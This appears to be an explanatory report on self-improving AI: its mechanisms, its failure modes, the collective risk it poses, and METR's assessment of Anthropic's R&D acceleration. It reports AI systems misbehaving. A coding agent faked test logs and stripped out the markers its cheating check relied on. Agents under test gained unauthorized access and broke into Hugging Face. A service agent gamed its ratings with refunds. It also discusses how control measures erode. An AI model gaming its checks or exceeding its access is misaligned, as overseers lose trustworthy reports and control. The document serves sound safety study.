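# Uncontrolled self-improving AI as a common threat, and whether humanity can respond together

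## What is self-learning AI, and when is it unmoderated?

A self-learning AI system keeps changing its own knowledge, skills or code, either from experience or from data it produces itself. In contrast, companies usually train a model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, on a huge body of text, then fix its weights (the numbers inside it) and release it. The model then stays the same until the company trains another. A self-learning system is unmoderated when it runs without people checking what it learns, which changes it keeps and what it may act on. Many researchers fear that such a system could grow very capable after people had lost the ability to correct it, and that the harm would reach far beyond the company or country that built it. Competing companies and states would then face a danger that none of them could deal with alone.

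The argument behind this fear is much older than the technology, and writers on the subject usually date it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The reasoning leaves open how large each step would be and how long it would take. Good was hopeful, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

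### Five ways for a system to improve itself

Good had no working example to describe. Today there are several, all much narrower than his machine.

In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and adjusts itself based on which side won, so every improvement also gives it a stronger opponent. Silver and colleagues used this method in 2017 to train programs to superhuman strength in chess and Go, according to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

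Language models can train on their own output in a similar way if something can check the answers. The model writes many attempts at a mathematics problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and the model learns from the marks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, link recent progress in mathematics and coding to this method. They leave open how far it will carry over to fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

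A system can also learn from its users after release. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), or learning from rewards. The company collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward scores and uses those scores to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. One round takes about five hours. The reported gains for Composer 1.5 are modest, with users sending about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate reward score. If a user answers "that's the wrong file", the training compares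 the model's original response with the one it would have given had it already seen the complaint.

The fourth way is for a system to rewrite its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are unachievable in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and working routines. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version is then tested, and the cycle repeats. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of software repair problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The language model never changed, but the agent had gained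 better editing tools and a routine for making several attempts and picking the best. In a comparison run where one fixed agent made all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. This is fair evidence that the self-modification itself mattered, although the tests measured only coding ability.

Lastly, AI can do the research that produces a successor, which is what Good had in mind. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tested this as an ordinary user. In a single prompt, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of them, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, unsurprisingly given how little compute (computing power) an ordinary user gets. Conitzer concludes only that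 AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, not that it can come up with radically new ideas. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, already give AI a growing part of this work.

### Open-ended learning and recursive self-improvement

In open-ended learning, a system has no fixed final task and keeps generating new problems and solutions for itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by Hughes and colleagues, which requires that what the system produces stay both novel and learnable for an observer. Random noise fails this test because it is always novel but can't be learned from. The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly open-ended. It keeps weaker agents in an archive because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one, and the lineage of its best agent twice fell below an earlier score. But its tasks stay the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues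 suggest that a later system could develop its tasks along with its agents.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI still. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, offer a stricter definition, which separates three layers of a system. The first, *h*, does the task. The second, *B*, holds the choices that govern how *h* learns, such as which data to train on. The third, *U*, is the procedure that changes *B*. With *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback and a prime for the next round, one cycle in simplified notation is:

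*h′* = *A*(*B*, *h*, *E*)

(*B′*, *U′*) = *U*(*B*, *h′*, *F*)

The first line describes ordinary learning, where *A* stands for the learning process. In the second line, *U* revises both the learning choices and itself, and the revised *U* makes the next revision. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. If it adds "run the tests first" to its standing instructions, it has changed *h*. If it changes the rule by which it picks training examples, so that it sees more corrected mistakes of this kind, it has changed *B*. The process counts as recursive only if the agent changes how it searches for such rules and then uses the new method. Self-play is not recursive in this sense because its learning rule never changes. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026), an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closer. It merges the agent that does the tasks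 and the agent that modifies agents into one program, so the part that produces improvements can also be revised.

These definitions don't specify how much of the work people still do, and even the strict one allows for human approval. The policy writer Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is giving his own view, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the material for the next stretch of track. In strong recursion, the technology governs its own development, planning and building its successor by itself. Ball knows of no historical case of strong recursion. He reads the companies' own figures as evidence of weak recursion, because people still seem to set the tasks. He would permit weak recursion and supports laws to keep people in control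 of AI development.

The distinction is useful, but a project could gradually cross the line without anyone deciding that it should. Conitzer describes a case in which AI does all the work while people supply hardware and approve each step. The people may eventually stop understanding what is happening, yet keep approving steps because of the AI's argument that they are safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Such a judge may seldom overrule the program.

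### Four points where people can moderate the process

People can step in at four points. They can choose the data the system learns from, set the measure of success, decide which changes to keep and undo the bad ones, and limit the files, networks and machines the system can reach.

People can control a step in the loop without watching it all the time. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a model as self-improving only if the loop runs without continuous human supervision, so people influence such a system mostly beforehand, through its design. Some of that influence has already passed to machines. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a widely known collection of training text, for which a language model rated web pages by educational value and those ratings were used to train the filter.

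Three of the systems above compare as follows.

| | Self-play in chess and Go | Composer | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The program's own games | Users' real coding sessions, which the company collects and processes | Coding tasks from human-made benchmarks, and the agent's own logs |
| Measure of success | The rules of the game | A reward that staff design and revise | A fixed test score |
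| Which changes to keep | Automatic | Tests for significant regressions before each release | An automatic rule: a new agent stays if it runs and can still edit code |
| Permission to act | Moves on a board | Reading files, editing code and running commands while a user directs the work | An isolated environment with time limits and little network access |

These systems can't be ranked on a single scale from moderated to unmoderated. The self-play program has the least human involvement in its data and its changes, but it is harmless because it can only move pieces. Composer's staff watch it closely and have changed the reward after the model learned to exploit it. Yet it acts on real computers, and nobody can read billions of tokens every five hours or learn much by looking at a change in weights, so the staff check test results and usage statistics. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes about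 two weeks to produce its 80 versions, and its changes are ordinary program code that a person can read. An automatic rule decides which versions stay, but its developers can review the whole lineage afterwards.

Strict limits on a system's actions can make up for loose control elsewhere, as long as they hold. They have failed at least once. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI agents under test gained unauthorized internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A system may also gain the ability to change its controls. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the rules for its archive, but Zhang and colleagues list letting them do so as future work. Pu and colleagues warn that once a system can revise its own improvement procedure, earlier safety checks may no longer apply to it, and that it might also be able to revise auditing and the means of undoing changes. A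 system that people moderate at all four points today could therefore be much less moderated several versions later.

### When one party's system becomes everyone's danger

A chess program that trains itself overnight endangers nobody. Describing the larger worry about self-learning AI requires two terms. A collective threat is a danger that one party can cause and no other party can escape by acting alone. For example, if a contagious virus escapes from a laboratory, the disease can spread to a neighbouring country even if that country runs its own laboratories perfectly. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does better by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. Fishing fleets face this problem when stocks run low, because a fleet that holds back leaves its fish for the others to catch. A threat can be collective without raising this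 problem if each party gives up almost nothing to prevent it.

Several features would make self-improving AI a collective threat, most obviously its speed. If AI squeezed years of research into months, countries that took no part in that research would have as little time to adapt as those that did. Defences would also lag in some areas. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people must manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

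The effects would also be hard to contain. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that people would struggle to shut down. A system that pursues something other than what its developers intend might also pass that fault on to the next system if it helps build it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that essential institutions may come to rely on the same models, so one fault could disrupt many of them at once.

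A system that does exactly what its owners want could also be a threat. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between and within states work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A state that expected a rival to gain such a lead might attack first.

All of this is conditional. Chan and colleagues accept that AI may surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give everyone more time. They also accept that the spread of the technology may keep rivals evenly matched. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from a local failure to a global catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence of serious harm is not by itself evidence of extinction.

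Whether the threat creates a collective action problem depends on what developers give up by showing restraint. Checks at the four points take time and staff. A developer that drops them may get ahead and collect the profits, while the risk falls on everyone. Conitzer reports that at a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, the choice was framed as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook game in which each player gains by defecting, but both end up worse off if both defect than if neither does. Some of those present rejected the comparison. They have a point, at least for the worst outcomes, because a party that expects to perish in the catastrophe gains little by being the one to cause it.

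## What goes wrong when AI learns or changes itself without human checks?

A self-learning system can go wrong even if its designers mean well and nobody attacks it. It may learn something harmful and retain it, or learn to score well without doing its job. Updates can gradually weaken its safety training, and faults can carry over into later versions. Researchers have produced all of these failures in experiments, mostly with small models or artificial tasks. They know much less about systems that also revise the rules they use to choose their own changes.

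### Harmful input that the system keeps

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft wanted it to chat like a young American and learn from its conversations. Within hours, users were sending it racist and sexist messages, and Tay was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, apologized, and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Many of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than popular accounts suggest. It still shows that a company may have little time to react once the public supplies the data.

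A modern AI agent can download code from the internet and turn it into a reusable tool. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and presented the resulting 371 samples to six language models as material for new tools. The model that refused most often, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, did so only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling it to judge each project's safety first raised that rate to only 69%.

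Agents also made unsafe tools of their own. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and the agent could write a tool for it. In the second, the archive might contain a file path crafted to reach other parts of the computer. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a security hole or they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The main results don't compare these agents with ones that start afresh on the second task, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from reusing tools rather than from careless programming in general.

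### High scores without the intended result

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way success is measured instead of doing the intended task. Any trained system may do this, but a self-learning system also builds on whatever behavior scored well.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that stored past conversations and the users' ratings in its memory. It behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed, even though the language model's weights had never changed.

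The same researchers wrote 40 cases in which a memory of past successes pointed towards a bad shortcut. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the memory. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Because the researchers designed every case to invite the shortcut, these figures measure how susceptible the models are and give little indication of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

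The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, is an unplanned example. It sometimes claimed to have run a testing program when it had not, and made up a log in which every test passed. Sakana AI, which built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later took the fake log as proof that its changes worked.

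Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this habit, scoring it with an automatic check for faked tool use. Over 150 rounds, one version achieved a partial fix and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect score after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers that the check relied on, against explicit instructions, and without fixing the underlying problem. The developers caught this because the system's archive records every change to the code. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

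A score can also stop reflecting real performance even when the system does not cheat. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, when tests have a time limit, guarantees for a single update do not carry over to a series of updates. Suppose a program can solve 20 tasks, but all of them too slowly to count, so its score is 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks one of the slow ones. The score rises by one each time, so a rule that accepts only higher scores accepts every update. After ten updates the score is 10, but the program can solve only 10 tasks instead of 20. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Nobody yet knows how fast the gap could grow if the system adapted to the timing of the retests.

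Pu and colleagues cite a practical case of the same pattern, in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an external measure of correctness fell.

### Safety training that wears away

Alignment is the extent to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers improve it partly by training models to refuse harmful requests, but later learning can unintentionally undo that training. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. All of the models became less safe. In two training runs of 200 steps, with tests every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

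Memory alone can have a similar effect. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds summarizing strategies from its own software repair work. Afterwards, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told it to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%.

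In another test, a program used ordinary programming problems to search for the best routine for an agent. The winning routine was to produce three answers and choose the best. With this seemingly harmless routine, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, even when the details were harmful.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), a newer study, shows how far this can go over many rounds of self-distillation, the technique that turns users' complaints into training in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. The model learns to answer as it would if given an extra cue. In the experiment, each updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

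The researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests that both had initially refused or answered safely. The cue was the word "Excellent". After repeated rounds, Phi-4 complied with 94% of 440 other unsafe requests, up from 26%, and Qwen3 complied with 97%, up from 31%. Performance on mathematics and on following instructions held up, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

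The cue "I like Owls" had a similar effect, while "Do not help with my request" did not make the models more compliant. In a more realistic version, a simulated user praised the model's refusals, and compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that each round then amplifies the shift.

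These are worst-case figures because the researchers reported the version that scored as most harmful before the models' answers degenerated into nonsense, which happens with enough rounds. Harmless training requests picked at random did not cause the problem, but harmless requests that the researchers selected with a special method raised compliance to between 53% and 83%, depending on the model and the training variant.

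### Flaws that pass to successors

Self-improving systems keep much of what earlier versions learned or changed, so a fault can persist and do more damage than one that disappears with the next version. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system that can revise even the part of itself that produces improvements. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with self-signed certificates, which means no outside authority had vouched for the sites' identity. To complete these tasks, the system added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. Further rounds on clean tasks did not remove the instruction.

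One model can also pick up a trait from another model's output, even when that output shows no sign of the trait. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite research on this effect, which is called subliminal learning. For example, a fondness for owls can pass between models through sequences of numbers, and a person reading those numbers would find nothing to object to.

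Finding a flaw doesn't necessarily remove it either. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise small programs that must check for permission before they act. The original program checked every time. A revised version saved money by storing the answer, which was safe under the existing rules and passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone further up the chain could withdraw permission without updating the local record. The revised program kept acting on the withdrawn permission, while the original still worked correctly.

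In 48 runs, the researchers combined this set-up with existing self-improvement software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for its archive. When the software chose programs by their old scores, 22 runs kept an unsafe program to the end, even though each run's archive contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs under the new rules removed every unsafe choice on the main tests and left three on a fresh set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions in all 22 failed runs, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem on a separate task.

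If the current program is unsafe and every proposed replacement fails the tests, a rule of "keep what we have" leaves the unsafe one running. The system needs a safe version to fall back on, or it must pause. Safety also depends on which version the next repair starts from. The researchers took 42 faulty programs and ran six rounds of repairs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models revised the faulty version, compared with only one when they went back to the original.

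### When the selection process itself changes

In nearly all of these experiments, people set the tests and the rule for keeping a change. Some systems already do part of that job themselves. In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and learns from the grades, and in a later variant it also learns to grade better. Gong and colleagues warn that if a grader learns from answers it previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots. A rising score would then be hard to interpret, because the grading standard might have changed while the quality of the answers stayed the same.

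Direct evidence is scarce. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process fixed because changing it too would have required far more compute. Hyperagents could edit its own improvement procedure, but the harmful change in Roesner and Kohno's experiment was an instruction to the part that does the tasks. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems with revisable improvement procedures mostly measure gains in capability and seldom test whether safety rules and human intervention still work afterwards. The danger is plausible, and the smaller failures show how it could begin, but nobody has yet studied how it develops over a long run.

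### Six manifestations of risk

Gong and colleagues sort the failures into six manifestations. One update can show several at once, and they can appear in any order.

| Manifestation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | The system's priorities move away from its intended goals | A service agent pursues high ratings by giving refunds |
| Error accumulation and amplification | Later steps build on earlier mistakes | An agent relies on its own fake test log |
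| Experience contamination | False, biased or hostile material enters what the system keeps | An agent turns malicious code into a tool |
| Safety-property erosion | A safety rule weakens while performance holds up or improves | Refusals disappear under self-distillation |
| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The standard for judging updates changes, or was biased from the start | Old scores keep an unsafe program running |
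| Risk inheritance and propagation | A flaw reaches later versions or other systems | Later versions inherit the instruction to skip certificate checks |

The scheme is useful mainly for deciding what to test. A developer who examines only the latest version may miss an error that has been building up since much earlier. Gong and colleagues note that many of the studies they cite examined a single round of training, which cannot show drift over a series of updates. If several descendants of one system share a fault, they may have inherited it or all been exposed to the same bad data. Only a record of where each change came from can show which happened.

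### How small risks add up

Even a low failure rate matters if a system updates often enough. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of adding a lasting flaw that nobody notices. The chance that an update adds no such flaw is then 0.99, and the chance of at least one flaw after 200 updates is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%

At Composer's pace of one round every five hours or so, 200 updates take six weeks.

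Now suppose a better check catches 90% of these flaws before release. The chance of a flaw falls to 0.1% per update, and the chance of at least one after 200 updates falls to 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. But the risk grows with more updates, and after 2,000, a little over a year at Composer's pace, it is back to about 86%. To keep the risk over 200 updates below 5%, the check would have to catch more than 97% of the flaws.

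The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. The calculation also assumes that updates are independent and that no one ever repairs a flaw. If many flaws have a common cause, some runs will collect several and others none, so the chance of at least one is lower than 87%. And if every later update has a 5% chance of fixing a flawed system, the system will be flawed only about one-sixth of the time in the long run. But the formula counts only separate flaws, so it leaves out gradual damage. In the self-distillation experiment, the harm came from many small shifts, and a reviewer looking at any one of them might have found nothing wrong.

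One response is to set a limit for the whole run instead of judging each update by itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a cap on the "false evolution rate", roughly the rate at which a process accepts changes that are not real improvements. Developers would choose the cap in advance, and the rule for accepting updates would have to keep the process within it throughout. The guarantee applies to a task score, so it can't protect anything the score leaves out.

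### Real gains and working safeguards

Self-training often does what its developers want. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a text collection filtered using a language model's ratings, scored 12% higher on a broad knowledge test and 24% higher on a science test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also seem to be real. The system developed its best agent using one language model. With a newer model, that agent solved 59.5% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent on the same model. It also did about twice as well as the starting agent on Polyglot, a set of coding problems not used in its development. An agent that had only learned to exploit its original test would be very unlikely to do so well in these other tests. Apart from the cheating, the system's developers found no harmful behaviour.

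Some safeguards work without giving up the benefits. In the main experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, two methods ended with fully correct programs. One tested every new version in full, and the other returned to an earlier version that still passed the current tests. Both still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, although the tests cost extra. Simple instructions worked less well. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, they reduced the damage but seldom restored a system's original level of safety.

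It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier models. Newer models have surpassed those Shao and colleagues used, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers can also test more thoroughly before each release. But size alone is little reason for reassurance, since among six Qwen3 models, harmful answers increased more in the larger models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far more capable than any of these models, but they were being tested at the time, not retraining themselves, so the incident provides little evidence about self-training.

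Developers use self-distillation to make models better at useful work, such as coding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on requests that were not meant to improve the model's abilities, and they list as an open question whether safety also erodes when self-distillation makes a model more capable.

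## Is AI already improving itself, and could the process run away?

AI already does much of the work of building better AI, although people still direct it. The best outside evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and AI is probably the main reason. For the process to run away, each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, even as the remaining problems got harder. There is no clear evidence yet that this is happening, and most of the data that might settle the question are secret.

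### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site. The team held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and some of the company's forecasts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

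Most of the team came to believe that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an easily checked result. It is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

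The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders who looked only at released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

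### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and AI progress has depended heavily on growing compute. A large acceleration would probably need a large increase in something else.

Anthropic trains its models with more compute every year, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it in late 2025, but Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that they are less convincing explanations of why it has lasted. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

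The scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers also told METR that they could now give Claude many ideas at once and see which ones worked. Both observations are consistent with AI having caused the faster climb, but neither is enough to establish a figure as exact as 80%.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought, and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Training runs and experiments take time however quickly someone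 writes the code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described early signs that it soon might. This is still what Dean Ball calls weak recursion, in which people use a technology to make better versions of it.

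### Doubts about the figure

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods have improved), forecasts for future models, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

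Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR on a very important question, as METR itself points out.

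METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. These weaknesses don't show that the main finding is wrong, but they would matter less if others could see the data.

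The choice of tasks may inflate the result. Training on a model's own output works best when a program can check the answers, and AECI covers mainly tasks of this kind. Scores could therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness in work where success is hard to check quickly. The result could also be too low. METR notes that AECI has sometimes understated real-world effects, and Rodriguez points to mathematics, where scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

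The best models also score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so further gains hardly show. A METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The acceleration figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Another explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

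The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, after adjusting for the size of Claude Mythos's training run. The run was much larger than those of earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Accounting for that jump makes the underlying trend less steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence his reply rests on. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who had only public data to work with, expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced, Rodriguez reports.

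Even at the lower figure of 1.4 times the old pace, Anthropic would make nearly 17 months' worth of progress in a year. But METR studied only one company, so its findings can't show whether AI is speeding up research as much elsewhere.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

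These numbers are self-reported, and companies have no standard method for producing them. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise is too large to dismiss as a small rating error, but the index measures who does the work rather than how quickly models improve. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and gain little if people still did the slowest ones.

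Figures about code have a similar weakness. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, says Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's average engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

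The same company data give some idea of how Anthropic supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions the agents made that month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Machines therefore do nearly all the routine supervision, though people still set the direction.

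OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance both AI capabilities and alignment, and says it is making strong progress, The Indian Express reports. This is a target, not a measured result, and the company has an obvious interest in appearing to be on course.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic has set a warning threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration", the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to be monitoring its own AI development more closely and to have made its models much harder to steal.

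According to a news report on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company had become less confident in this judgement because AI models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its size and the way it framed the questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line.

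Anthropic had described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2", and METR's calculation from the company's private data gave 1.97, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is below 2. The choice of baseline matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as in the past but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would today without AI.

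In a statement on 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed, its position relative to the threshold and new safety measures. According to Rodriguez, the company then said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It said only that it was evaluating the implications.

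### When each improvement speeds up the next

A company can cross Anthropic's line without setting off a runaway, because it can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. A runaway requires feedback strong enough to keep shortening the time between improvements, and a simple model shows how strong it must be.

Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of hardware and AI does all the developer's research. Software capability, *S*, is the amount of useful research the AI can do on that hardware. Cumulative research input, *I*, is all the research anyone has put into the software so far. The strength of the feedback depends on *r*, the number of times *S* doubles for each doubling of *I*.

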